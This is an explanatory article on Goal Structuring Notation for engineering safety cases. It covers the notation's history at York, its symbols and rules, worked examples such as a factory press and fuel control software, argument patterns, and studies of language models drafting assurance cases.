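# Goal Structuring Notation (GSN): drawing, reusing and reviewing safety arguments

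## What GSN is for, where it came from and who uses it

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. Engineers use it mainly for safety cases, in which the maker or operator of an aircraft, a signalling system or a medical device argues that it is safe enough to use. Boxes hold the claims, arrows lead from each claim down to whatever supports it, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Researchers at the University of York developed the notation in the 1990s, and a group of volunteers now maintains it as a free standard.

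### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Tim Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, observed that absolute safety is unobtainable, so a safety case can only aim to show that a system is safe enough, by some notion of tolerable risk. The environment matters because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody could argue is safe without first saying what people will do with it. The more general term is assurance case, which covers arguments for security and other properties as well as safety.

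A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them, but the argument is often missing. Suppose a control system has two "lanes", duplicate channels that can each do the job alone. The claim is that the system meets its safety requirements. The evidence is a set of calculated hardware failure rates and an analysis that looks for any single cause that could disable both lanes. A reader who has only the claim and the evidence must work out how they are connected. The argument is that two lanes are enough provided they fail independently, that the calculations show each lane fails rarely, and that the analysis shows the lanes do fail independently.

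Kelly had reviewed a number of safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident) but little explanation of how these related to the safety objectives. Kelly remarked that a company could have a document called the Safety Case without actually having a safety case.

### Arguments lost in prose

Under the older approach to safety regulation, an authority specified what to build and how, and a company that complied did not have to argue that the result was safe. John Rushby (2015) traces the change in Britain in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. The nuclear industry had been writing safety cases since the 1950s. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods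 open. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry too.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. According to Rushby, the demand for an explicit argument dates from the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for critical functions such as emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit the computers into the existing kind of safety case, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence showed that the plant met its goals.

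That argument was still prose, and it grew with the systems it described. *Safety Case Development* (Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, 1995) describes a typical safety case as a single linear document that summarised and linked many others. The three York researchers invariably had to annotate a safety case and add their own cross-references to follow it. They often found a convincing argument in the end, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". Some of the reasoning was not written down and was known only to a few key people on the project.

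Kelly later printed a two-sentence excerpt from a real industrial safety case. The first sentence carries forward some assumptions from a numbered section of another document. The second, which is not quite grammatical, refers to "hazard 17" in a section of yet another document, and mentions that the operators will need limits on test operation while somebody gathers data on the extent of the problem. A reviewer could easily miss that the hazard is not yet fully understood. Kelly thought prose could work, and printed a clear example alongside the bad one. The problem was that not every engineer writes well, and that text full of cross-references gives different readers different ideas of what the argument is.

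Wilson and colleagues denied that York was responding to a wave of unsound safety cases. In their experience the work of safety engineers was usually sound, "if not obviously compelling", and the problems they listed mainly concerned cost. An obscure argument is expensive to review. It is also expensive to maintain, because nobody can tell which parts of the reasoning are affected when the system changes, and Wilson and colleagues expected real flaws to creep in as a result.

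### From Toulmin to goal structures

York's first attempt at a remedy was a publicly funded project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager), which used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model divides a step of reasoning into a claim, the grounds for it (the facts of the case) and a warrant, the general rule that justifies inferring the claim from those facts. The reason for trusting the rule is called its backing. The model also allows for exceptions and for a qualifier, such as "probably". In the two-lane example, the analyses are the grounds, the warrant is that independent lanes will very rarely fail together, and probability theory is the backing.

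ASAM tried to apply this model directly to industrial safety cases, but it did not meet the industrial users' needs. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, written in about 2013, they wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The argument for an aircraft, for example, starts from a claim about the whole machine and has to work down through its systems and their hazards to particular test reports. Toulmin's layout is good for analysing a single step of an argument but offers much less help with organising hundreds of them.

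The successor project, ASAM-II, took the missing hierarchy from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system has to do. Methods such as KAOS break a broad goal into smaller ones until each is definite enough to assign to a part of the system. York combined this approach with Toulmin's ideas and called the result "goal hierarchies". The project's industrial partners, including Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register, piloted it.

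Rushby calls Toulmin's continuing influence on the field "unfortunate". In ordinary logic, one can check that a conclusion follows without knowing anything about the subject: given A, and given that A implies B, then B, whatever the letters stand for. Toulmin was interested in disputes over subjects like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. Rushby would rather keep it, but accepts that a safety argument can't be a proof, since no one can test every path through a program or foresee every circumstance, and that classical logic may need adjusting to allow for this.

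Three people at York did most of the early work. John McDermid, the professor of software engineering, published a paper in 1994 on the software tool that the research had produced for building safety arguments. Stephen Wilson, a research associate from 1993 to 1997, was first author of the 1995 paper on the failings of prose. Kelly arrived at York as a research student in 1994, co-wrote that paper, and later became a professor there.

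In 1995 the notation was looser than it is now. A goal was "a requirement, target or constraint", usually owned by an interested party, whereas today it is a claim that is either true or false. The notation also had extra elements for recording constraints and choices between alternative strategies. Nobody had written down a definitive version, and early users such as Rolls-Royce got promising results but applied the notation inconsistently.

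Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, dealt with this. It gave the symbols clear meanings and set out a six-step method for building an argument with them. York regards the method as essential to the training courses through which many engineers learned GSN. The thesis became the work that people cite for the notation, though sometimes with the wrong date. A declaration at the front of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) dates it to 1988, but Kelly came to York only in 1994.

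### The community standard

By the mid-2000s GSN had users in many companies, and York staff founded a user club for them in 2006. Between 2007 and 2011 a group from industry and universities agreed on a common definition, which was published that November as Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). Its contributors included BAE Systems, Thales, the UK Ministry of Defence and Adelard, a London safety consultancy that sells software for drawing safety arguments.

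The group started on a second version almost at once, but its work stalled in 2014. In 2017 the work passed to a new working group on assurance cases at the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British non-profit body for people who work in system safety. The new group published the corrections its predecessor had already agreed as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), and left the more difficult material for version 3, which appeared in May 2021. Version 3 develops the notation for dividing an argument into modules, and adds ways to mark where an argument for confidence attaches and to draw challenges to a claim.

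Version 3 was still the latest edition in May 2026, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's web page *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*. Jane Fenn, a safety engineer at BAE Systems, chairs the working group. Anyone may copy or adapt the standard as long as they credit the group and indicate any changes.

### Who uses it

The aerospace, defence and railway industries were the first to use GSN. Kelly's 2003 list of applications included Eurofighter avionics, the Hawk training aircraft, submarine propulsion, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls, Swedish air traffic control and the extension of London's Jubilee Line.

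One military example from those years is partly public. An annex to the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for the Tornado combat aircraft, explains the notation before two further annexes use it. Evidently, not everyone who received a military safety case in 2004 could be expected to know how to read GSN. In the annex's small example, the top claim is that a subsystem's architecture is safe and suitable. Two claims support it, one about the design and one about the safety arguments. Design reviews are the evidence for the first, on the assumption that the specification is correct. The second has no support yet, and a symbol beneath it marks the gap. A note beside the first reads "Appropriate = ?", with another mark to show that someone still has to define the word. Readers would probably have missed an undefined "appropriate" in prose.

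According to the annex, the two real Tornado diagrams had so many elements that only the goals received numbers showing their parent goals. Goal 112, for example, is the second sub-goal of goal 11, which is the first sub-goal of goal 1.

The fullest source on GSN's spread after that is York's account of about 2013. York wrote it for a national exercise that grades universities partly on the influence of their research, so it is advocacy, but it names documents that others can check. GSN's strongest endorsement is in air traffic management, where, by York's description, a 2006 manual from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, required GSN arguments in safety case reports. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a safety case but only refers to GSN as a suitable technique, and an international railway handbook of 2013 calls it useful. For medical devices, York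 dates growing use from 2009, and guidance on infusion pumps from the US Food and Drug Administration cited Kelly's thesis in 2010. For health software, a technical specification from ISO (2025) on assurance cases offers GSN as an example of a recognised notation.

York reports that 75% of all UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. The figure came from Adelard, whose drawing tool had 3,000 licensed users at the time, most of them using it for GSN. Adelard's biggest user base was in defence, so it was in a position to know, but it also had a commercial interest in GSN appearing widely used. York gives no count behind the percentage, so the figure is best taken as a sign that GSN was common in British military aviation in about 2013.

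Even there it was never compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends the technique but adds that a safety case which takes another approach is not necessarily inferior. The public inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod also found GSN useful, though it harshly criticised the way people had used it. The method's popularity does not establish whether it makes anything safer. In 2021 *Safety Cases*, by the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reported that there had been little serious research into whether safety cases of any kind are worth the money and effort.

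### GSN, CAE and frontier AI

Safety cases have recently come into use for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, where GSN competes with Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which Adelard developed. CAE uses different shapes, and its arrows point upwards, from the evidence to the claim. The larger difference, as Rushby describes it, is that CAE emphasises the written justification for each step, while GSN emphasises the structure of the whole argument.

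Some of the best-known AI work uses CAE. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used it for a template arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses that template to study how much confidence such an argument deserves. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), from the university where GSN was developed, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should adopt the established methods of safety engineering, and they name GSN as an example of how engineers present safety arguments. They criticise the institute's template because a very broad claim in it, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. The criticism is fair, but it is a weak reason to change notation, since GSN also allows a claim to rest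 directly on evidence and developers would have to supply the missing steps in either notation.

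## How to draw a GSN argument: symbols, rules and a worked example

A GSN diagram contains six kinds of element and two kinds of arrow. The definitions here follow version 3 of the standard from the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

| Element | Shape | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | One full sentence that is either true or false, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
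| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below support the goal above | A short phrase, usually beginning "Argument by" or "Argument over" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase, such as "Fault tree for hazard H1" |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A reference to information, or a short explanation | A noun phrase for a reference, a full sentence for an explanation |
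| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason why a goal or strategy is acceptable | A full sentence |

A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means that the author has left that line of argument undeveloped.

### Links and scope

The SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and points from a claim down to its support. It may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It may not run directly from a strategy to a solution, so an author who uses a strategy has to state at least one more claim before citing evidence. The InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

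Arrows from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 mean that the author is asserting that G1 is true if G2 and G3 are both true. If a goal has two strategies under it, the argument likewise needs both. The Safety-Critical Systems Club added in version 3 of the GSN standard that the arrows under a goal form one indivisible step of reasoning.

A goal may support several parents, but loops are forbidden, so it may not support itself, even indirectly. The definition of the core notation in version 2 did not include this rule. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists the other changes, which are small. Every element must now have an identifier, which used to be optional. The letter on an assumption or justification may now be at the top right as well as the bottom right, and a shaded triangle is the recommended marker for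 an argument that continues on another page.

Each goal holds exactly one claim. "The cage is strong enough and correctly fitted" should be two goals, because a strength test supports only the first half.

A context attached to a goal or strategy applies to everything underneath it. The author need not repeat it lower down, and nothing lower down may contradict it. Assumptions work the same way, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so an author who needs it elsewhere must link or state it again. Version 2 was inconsistent about assumptions. In one sentence, an assumption applied to the entire argument, and in the next, it applied only to the part supporting the goal in question. Version 3 drops the first sentence and changes the scope in the second to "the relevant argument", which is rather vague.

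*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the text of version 3 into rules that a computer can apply. Under one of these rules, an invalid assumption also invalidates the goal or strategy it is attached to, even though it is drawn at the side of the diagram. In the two-lane control system, if the author merely assumed that the lanes fail independently and this turned out to be wrong, the main claim would be invalid.

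### The factory press in six steps

Kelly's six-step method works downwards from the top claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club illustrates it with a fictional automated press at a factory called the CCC Whatford Plant.

The author first states the top goal, that the press is acceptably safe to operate at the plant. The top goal must be the claim the reader ultimately cares about. An author who started with "Interlocks fitted to machinery" (an interlock stops a machine when, say, someone opens a guard) would tell the reader how somebody had tried to reduce a risk without claiming that the risk was lower.

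Step two is to record what a reader needs to understand the goal. Three contexts refer to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. None of them defines "acceptably safe", which is deliberate because the argument below the goal spells out what safety means for this press.

In step three, the author asks what would convince a reader that the goal is true. The press example uses two strategies, one to deal with every identified operating hazard and the other to comply with every applicable standard and regulation. In step four, the author defines the terms in these strategies by attaching a list of the hazards to the first and a list of the standards and regulations to the second. The author would also add any assumption behind a strategy, or justification for choosing it, at this step, but the press example has neither.

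Step five carries the strategies out, with one new goal for each hazard and each set of rules. The author then treats every new goal as in step one, a level further down. Step six applies when a goal is basic enough for evidence to support it directly, and the author adds a solution. As indented text, with some labels shortened, the result is:

- Goal G1: Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant
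  - Context C1: Press design
  - Context C2: Press operation
  - Context C3: CCC Whatford Plant
  - Strategy S1: Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards
    - Context C4: All identified operating hazards
    - Goal G2: Hazard of hands trapped by press plunger is sufficiently mitigated (not taken further)
    - Goal G3: Hazard of hands trapped by press drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated
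      - Goal G8: Motor, clutch and drive belts surrounded with safety cage
        - Goal G10: Design of press provides adequate protection features
          - Solution Sn11: Inspection report
      - Goal G9: Press will safely halt if safety cage tampered with (needs more argument)
    - Goal G4: Hazard of upper body trapped by press drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated (not taken further)
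  - Strategy S2: Argument of compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations
    - Context C5: All applicable safety standards and regulations
    - Goal G5: Press complies with UK work equipment regulations (not taken further)
    - Goal G6: Press complies with the UK law enacting the Machinery Directive (not taken further)
    - Goal G7: Programmable electronics comply with IEC 61508, a functional safety standard (not taken further)

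Branches can differ in depth. Only one goal separates G8 from its evidence, but G9, beside it, still needs an explanation of how the press detects tampering.

The branch that ends in the inspection report is weaker than it looks. The arrows mean that G10 should be enough to establish G8, but a press could have adequate protection features without having a cage. G10 also departs from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's own advice that the goal directly above a solution should unambiguously state a property of the evidence. "The inspection found a cage enclosing the motor, clutch and belts" would be a better goal. The solution should cite the relevant section of the report so that the reader doesn't have to search the whole document.

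### Starting from the evidence

A company may have tested and analysed a product without expecting to need a safety case, or it may have an old case to repair. For these situations, the Safety-Critical Systems Club adapts Kelly's steps to work upwards from existing evidence.

The author lists the evidence and asks what each item shows. Suppose one item is a fault tree analysis of a hazard. Its conclusions support the claim that the hazardous failure rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour, and its introduction supports another claim, that the analysts followed a company standard. Together these claims support a higher goal, that the system meets its failure-rate requirement. The author then describes the strategy (an argument over the product and the process) and adds the requirement specification as context.

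The author then works back down the structure to check that the two lower goals are enough to support the one above. The author might find that nobody has shown either that the analysts were competent or that no common cause could defeat several parts of the system at once. After filling the gaps, the author joins the new structure to a claim that the safety case already needs. The club recommends this approach only for people with experience of GSN, because it takes skill to see which pieces of evidence will combine into something useful.

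An author working downwards faces the opposite danger of reaching a goal and finding that the evidence for it is missing, incomplete or about a different version of the system. If a search turns up nothing better, the author has to weaken the claim to what the evidence supports and then revisit every claim above it. Suppose the press inspector looked at the motor and the clutch but not the drive belts. G8 can then mention only the motor and clutch, so G3 has no support where the belts are concerned, and G1 can't stand as written until someone inspects them.

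### Common mistakes

Some faults are visible in a single box. If a goal has two verbs, or several subjects before one verb, it probably contains more than one claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club calls the extreme form an "essay in the box", where a whole paragraph of argument is packed into one element and arrows can't link to the individual claims. Splitting the element up lets the structure show the argument. Words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "timely" need a context that defines them in verifiable terms. Even careful wording can mislead. If a warning light "shall flash momentarily", a British reader will expect it to flash briefly, while an American reader will expect it to flash soon.

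A word may also change meaning between a goal and its sub-goals. For example, "software" might cover everything on the computer in a high-level goal but only the application program in the goals beneath it. The argument then omits the operating system, though nobody decided to leave it out.

Evidence misplaced as context is harder to spot, because the diagram looks complete. In the club's example, a goal claims a failure rate below one in a million per year, and the system's fault tree is attached as context. Context should help a reader understand the claim, but a fault tree helps the reader believe it, so it belongs underneath as a solution. An author who states that the system has no common-mode failures (several parts failing in the same way) should mark that statement as an assumption rather than as context.

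A leap is a gap in the argument that only the author can fill. If G8 directly supported G1, a reader would have to work out why a cage around some belts makes a whole press safe. A leap can also occur between a goal and its evidence, as when the plant design is the only support for a claim that a plant has "defence in depth" (several independent layers of protection). Adding intermediate goals fixes both problems. For the plant, one could state that three independent systems will each shut it down when something abnormal occurs.

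A strategy should describe the argument without adding to it. "Interlocks used" is a statement about the machine, and should read "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks". A more serious mistake is to put a claim the argument needs in a strategy, because a claim there is never supported. The club's test is to delete every strategy and check whether the remaining claims still form a logical argument. For example, deleting the strategy "Argument over both lanes, which fail independently" removes the claim of independence. The argument depends on that claim, so it should have been a goal.

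The press example appears to pass this test, since G1 would rest on six goals instead of two strategies. But deleting S1 also removes the list of hazards attached to it. This is harmless only if attaching the list added no claim to the argument, and GSN has never been clear about whether it does.

### What a context element asserts

Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, examined the problem in version 1 of the standard and in Kelly's thesis. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) uses the example of the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", with the context "Control System Definition". The argument's writer might be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition, which somebody would have to check. The writer might only be identifying the system the argument is about, which leaves nothing to check. The context might also be a pointer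 to further reading, in which case its effect on the argument is unclear, since a reader could look up anything in the document.

Discussion with Kelly suggested another interpretation, in which the lower goals inherit the reader's understanding of the term rather than the document itself. The standard's ban on using context as evidence seems to rule out treating a context as a claim. But a 2011 method for arguing about confidence, which Kelly and Graydon both helped write, treated each context as an assertion that the material was appropriate and trustworthy.

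Graydon shows the danger with two reviewers who share the work on one argument. To apply this example to the press, suppose the hazard list omits fragments flying from a broken tool. The first reviewer examines strategy S1 and takes the list as an explanation of which hazards the author means. An explanation can't be false, so this reviewer accepts that the argument covers the listed hazards and moves on. The second reviewer examines the goals below, takes the same context as a claim that the list is complete, and assumes the first reviewer has checked it. This reviewer concludes that the press is safe from every credible hazard. The press then goes into service without either reviewer having looked for missing hazards.

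Graydon's remedy is to use context only to explain terms, in the form "X : Y". A reader should be able to replace a term with its explanation wherever the term occurs. No term may have two explanations in the same place, and explanations may not be circular. Anything that could be false has to go elsewhere, so the press argument would need an extra goal stating that the list contains all credible hazards. Graydon accepts that authors would have to write more.

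Version 3 keeps nearly all the wording that Graydon criticised. A context may still be either a reference or a statement. The ban on using it as evidence remains, but so does a remark that a contextual statement "makes an assertion", and the official list of changes has no entry for the core definition. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021), a formal model for software tools, allows a context to be either a claim taken as given or a reference to an artefact such as a document. Momcilovic and colleagues, working from the same standard, classed it only as a reference. As recently as May 2026, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, counted the scope and effect of context among the things that GSN leaves to expert judgement. (This Kelly is Jessica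 Kelly of the Fraunhofer institute in Munich.)

Version 3 allows, but does not require, an author to attach a separate confidence argument to a context. That argument could cover whether a hazard list is complete. Graydon's definition has had more direct influence on draft text for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4*, from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium. The draft adopts the definition by name, along with the rules against circular and competing explanations. However, it also allows the explanation to be blank if there is a reference to something else, which brings back some of the old vagueness.

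Until the standard specifies how to show that a hazard list is complete, it is safest to make completeness a goal. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's own examples differ. One has "All relevant hazards are identified" as a goal, another makes a similar statement an assumption, and the press example has neither. With an assumption, the reader can at least see that completeness is being assumed, but only a goal has to be supported by evidence.

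### Text instead of diagrams

In *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 working paper, Michael Holloway of NASA argues that people who prefer words to pictures are likely to find GSN confusing or at least unappealing, and he counts himself among them. Lawyers and philosophers, whose work depends on argument, write almost entirely in prose. He rewrites one GSN argument in five ways: ordinary prose, prose with labelled claims and evidence, an indented outline, a two-column proof with a reason beside each statement, and nested brackets like those in the programming language LISP. Holloway had not tested whether any of these worked better than a diagram, and thought a fair experiment would be very hard to design. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two more formats, one based on a monograph and one on a table.

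The current proposal is more developed. Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, defines a small set of fixed phrases that introduce the parts of an argument. The drive-machinery branch of the press might look like this, with the last line invented for illustration:

```
Believing
    The hazard of hands trapped by the <drive machinery>
    is sufficiently mitigated
is justified by these premises
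    A safety cage surrounds the <drive machinery>
    The press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage
with these bindings
    <drive machinery> : the motor, clutch and drive belts
unless
    An operator can reach the belts through the cage
```

The "bindings" do what Graydon wanted context to do. Each ties a term to a definition, a thing or a document, and a term must keep the same binding throughout the text. Objections have a set place beside the claim, in the "unless" part. An engineer can write all this in a text editor and track changes with the version control that programmers already use.

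Holloway predicted in 2008 that text would become the main form for safety arguments, with diagrams in a supporting role. By 2023 Holloway knew of at least five organisations using FAN internally, but none had published its work, so the prediction is still far from coming true. When one item supports several parts of an argument, a diagram can show it once, with an arrow from each place that relies on it, whereas an outline has to repeat it or refer back. Holloway's own short outline contains an entry that reads "same as Context 1.1-b". One such reference is harmless, but the old prose safety cases were hard to follow because they contained hundreds.

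## Reusing and dividing arguments: patterns and modules

Safety cases often repeat arguments from earlier ones. A company that has argued that one braking system is safe will argue for its successor in much the same way, and by the 1990s engineers were already copying text between projects. *Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, proposes a more careful form of reuse based on patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks and choices for an engineer to complete for each new system. The paper is undated, but its worked example is from February 1997.

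### What copying gets wrong

The most dangerous problem with copying was that the new system might differ from the old one in a way that broke an assumption. Copying also left no record, so if somebody found a fault in an argument, nobody knew which other safety cases contained it. Reuse depended on someone noticing the opportunity by chance, and companies had no way of recording what their best engineers knew about making a safety case.

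The remedy was the pattern, an idea that came from architecture by way of software. The architect Christopher Alexander had described recurring features that make buildings pleasant to use. In his example, a courtyard works if it has a way through, something to look at and a view out, but is "dead" if it has three solid walls and no second exit. Programmers applied the idea to recurring program designs and added a standard set of headings for explaining each one. Kelly and McDermid adopted those headings because a diagram alone doesn't show where its argument shouldn't be used.

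Version 3 of the GSN standard also requires a written description of the pattern. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists twelve topics for it, including the pattern's name, purpose and known uses. The most important for safety are applicability (the circumstances and assumptions under which the argument works), consequences (what the author still has to support after applying the pattern) and implementation (which covers the known pitfalls).

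Kelly and McDermid's full example deals with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", and sorts hazards into three classes. The author must show that no intolerable risks remain and that the negligible ones are in fact negligible. For each tolerable risk, the author argues that the hazard comes with some benefit, that engineers have reduced the risk, and that reducing it further would cost disproportionately more. According to the notes, the definitions of the three classes must cover every level of risk, or the argument could miss a hazard that falls between them.

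The notes also mistakenly state that the hazard log is sufficient evidence if no "tolerable" risks were ever present, where the diagram requires "intolerable". The next sentence makes the meaning clear, but a mistake in a pattern can be repeated each time someone copies it.

### The pattern symbols

| Symbol | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed text, with a small triangle under the element | A blank to fill in, such as {System X} | None |
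| The triangle combined with the hollow diamond | Fill in the blank, then develop the argument below | None |
| Solid ball on a link | "Many": repeat the link and what is below it | A number or range; one or more if there is no label |
| Hollow ball on a link | "Optional": the author may leave out the link and the argument below it | None |
| Solid diamond | A choice between supporting elements | "m of n", such as "1 of 3"; any number from one to all if there is no label |

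One of Kelly and McDermid's smaller patterns shows how these work together. The top goal is that {System X} is safe. A "many" link leads to the goal that {Function Y} is safe, which the author repeats for every safety-related function. Safe functions can still interfere with one another, so the author must also choose between a goal that the functions are independent and a goal that their interactions are harmless.

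In a pattern with a choice, a ball above the diamond repeats the whole choice, while a ball below it repeats only one branch. Users of earlier versions confused choices with options, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, so version 3 defines the choice symbol separately.

### Nine goals from a template and a table

A finished argument should normally have no blanks left. Version 3 allows one exception, the template, which is a pattern published with its blanks still in place and a table of everything that goes into them. This saves the author from drawing pages of nearly identical boxes. A symbol attached to the template's top element refers the reader to the table.

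The standard's example is for aircraft software. Leaving aside one goal about confidence, the template has four goals, here slightly reworded:

1. <Software Y> is acceptably safe to operate within <system Z>.
2. The contribution of <software Y> to the hazards of <system Z> is acceptable.
3. The contribution of <software Y> to <hazard X> is acceptably managed. (Repeat for each hazard.)
4. <Contribution W> of <software Y> to <hazard X> is acceptably managed. (Repeat for each contribution.)

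For the engine, Y is the fuel control software, and the table lists two hazards:

| Hazard | Ways in which the software may contribute |
|---|---|
| Fuel starvation | Managing fuel distribution, the fuel pump and the fuel cut-off valve |
| Fuel exhaustion | Managing fuel monitoring and fuel jettison |

The first two goals appear once each, the third appears twice and the fourth five times, which makes nine:

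- Fuel control software is acceptably safe within the engine system
  - Its contribution to engine hazards is acceptable
    - Its contribution to fuel starvation is acceptably managed
      - Fuel distribution is acceptably managed
      - The fuel pump is acceptably managed
      - The cut-off valve is acceptably managed
    - Its contribution to fuel exhaustion is acceptably managed
      - Fuel monitoring is acceptably managed
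      - Fuel jettison is acceptably managed

The five lowest goals still need support elsewhere in the safety case. A separate confidence argument also includes, for each hazard, the goal that the engineers have found every way the software could contribute to it.

The expansion printed in the standard shows how easily filling in the blanks can go wrong. One goal refers to "Fuel Control software Y", which still contains the placeholder letter, and the five lowest goals are barely grammatical because the phrases in the table don't fit the sentence they are inserted into. The working group suggests that drawing tools could fill in the blanks automatically. That would prevent the stray letter, but someone would still have to word the table so that the results made sense.

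Neither the template nor the table can establish that the list of hazards is complete. As in the press argument, a hazard missing from the list would produce no goal. The template assumes that all system hazards "have been correctly identified". Hawkins and Kelly explain why in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, from which the working group took the pattern. Hazards belong to the whole system, so an argument about the software alone can't identify them. They accept the assumption only if a system-level argument supports it.

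### Patterns for software and machine learning

The patterns in Kelly's thesis were useful fragments that did not connect with one another. Weaver's later York thesis (2003) linked a set of software patterns, but Hawkins and Kelly found them too rigid and too focused on known kinds of failure. Their own catalogue has five patterns that join into one software argument. The first is the basis of the fuel control template, and the others extend the argument down through the levels of design, from software requirements towards the code.

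At each level, the author argues that the engineers have correctly carried over the safety requirements from the level above, and that the new level of design adds no dangerous errors. The author then has to support each requirement by citing tests or analysis at that level or by tracing it to the next level down, or both. In the pattern, a link back to the start represents tracing to the next level. GSN bans circular arguments, but it allows this loop because each pass creates new goals about a lower level.

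An author may replace the first two arguments with assumptions, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that this significantly weakens the case. They recommend justifying such decisions with an "argument justification" pattern, which is not one of the five in the catalogue. They report that case studies showed the benefits of the patterns. Such studies can show that engineers can use a pattern, but not that it improves the resulting safety case.

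Hawkins and other York researchers later took the same approach to machine learning. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has argument patterns that engineers fill in while they develop the component.

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tried an adapted version on an existing product, the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. They used only three of the stages, for scope, requirements and deployment. To find possible malfunctions, they put "wrongly" in front of each of five functions, as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". This gave five malfunctions, but "wrongly" does little to suggest a correct prediction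 that arrives too late, which is also dangerous. The patterns would not have revealed the omission, because they start from the hazards the analysts supply.

### Language models that fill in patterns

Ordinary software can fill in a template once somebody has made the table. Language models might help earlier, by finding the information in a company's documents and wording the claims. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects AI to generate certification documents, according to a roadmap quoted in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). Graydon and Lehman, both NASA researchers, wanted to know "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

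The first experiments used models that are now old. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), GPT-4 produced 32 safety cases for comparison with two existing ones. A 2024 study used patterns, and its data include 185 cases written by GPT-4o and five written by people. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), Ikhwantri and Marijan compared the generated cases in both sets with the human ones. By their measure, the models recovered 99% of the elements in the human cases in the first set and 75% in the second. The links between elements matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that the models captured content more reliably than structure.

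The evidence for that is weak. Ikhwantri and Marijan's method pairs human elements with generated ones to maximize overall similarity, but its definition sets no minimum similarity. A generated case with enough elements could therefore score well regardless of their content. In the first set, the generated cases had about 16 elements on average and the human ones about 12, so a score near 100% is unsurprising. The average text similarity was only 0.04 in that set and 0.11 in the other. The problem with the link scores is that the original data had no links for the generated cases, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

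Odu and colleagues also had a model re-create their self-driving safety case. They gave it the sixteen documents and other products of their own manual work, and concluded that collaboration between people and models was promising. The model started with a completed hazard analysis, so the experiment did not test whether it could find the hazards itself.

The most realistic test so far uses CAE rather than GSN. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used a model to search a small company's documents and draft arguments that its wildfire monitor met seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The model wrote 70 assurance cases containing 356 items of evidence, of which 307 (86%) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as a sign of gaps in the company's documentation. Some may reflect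 such gaps, but the model could also have missed a document or invented the evidence. The 86% measures only whether a reference exists, so an irrelevant test report would count as much as a good one.

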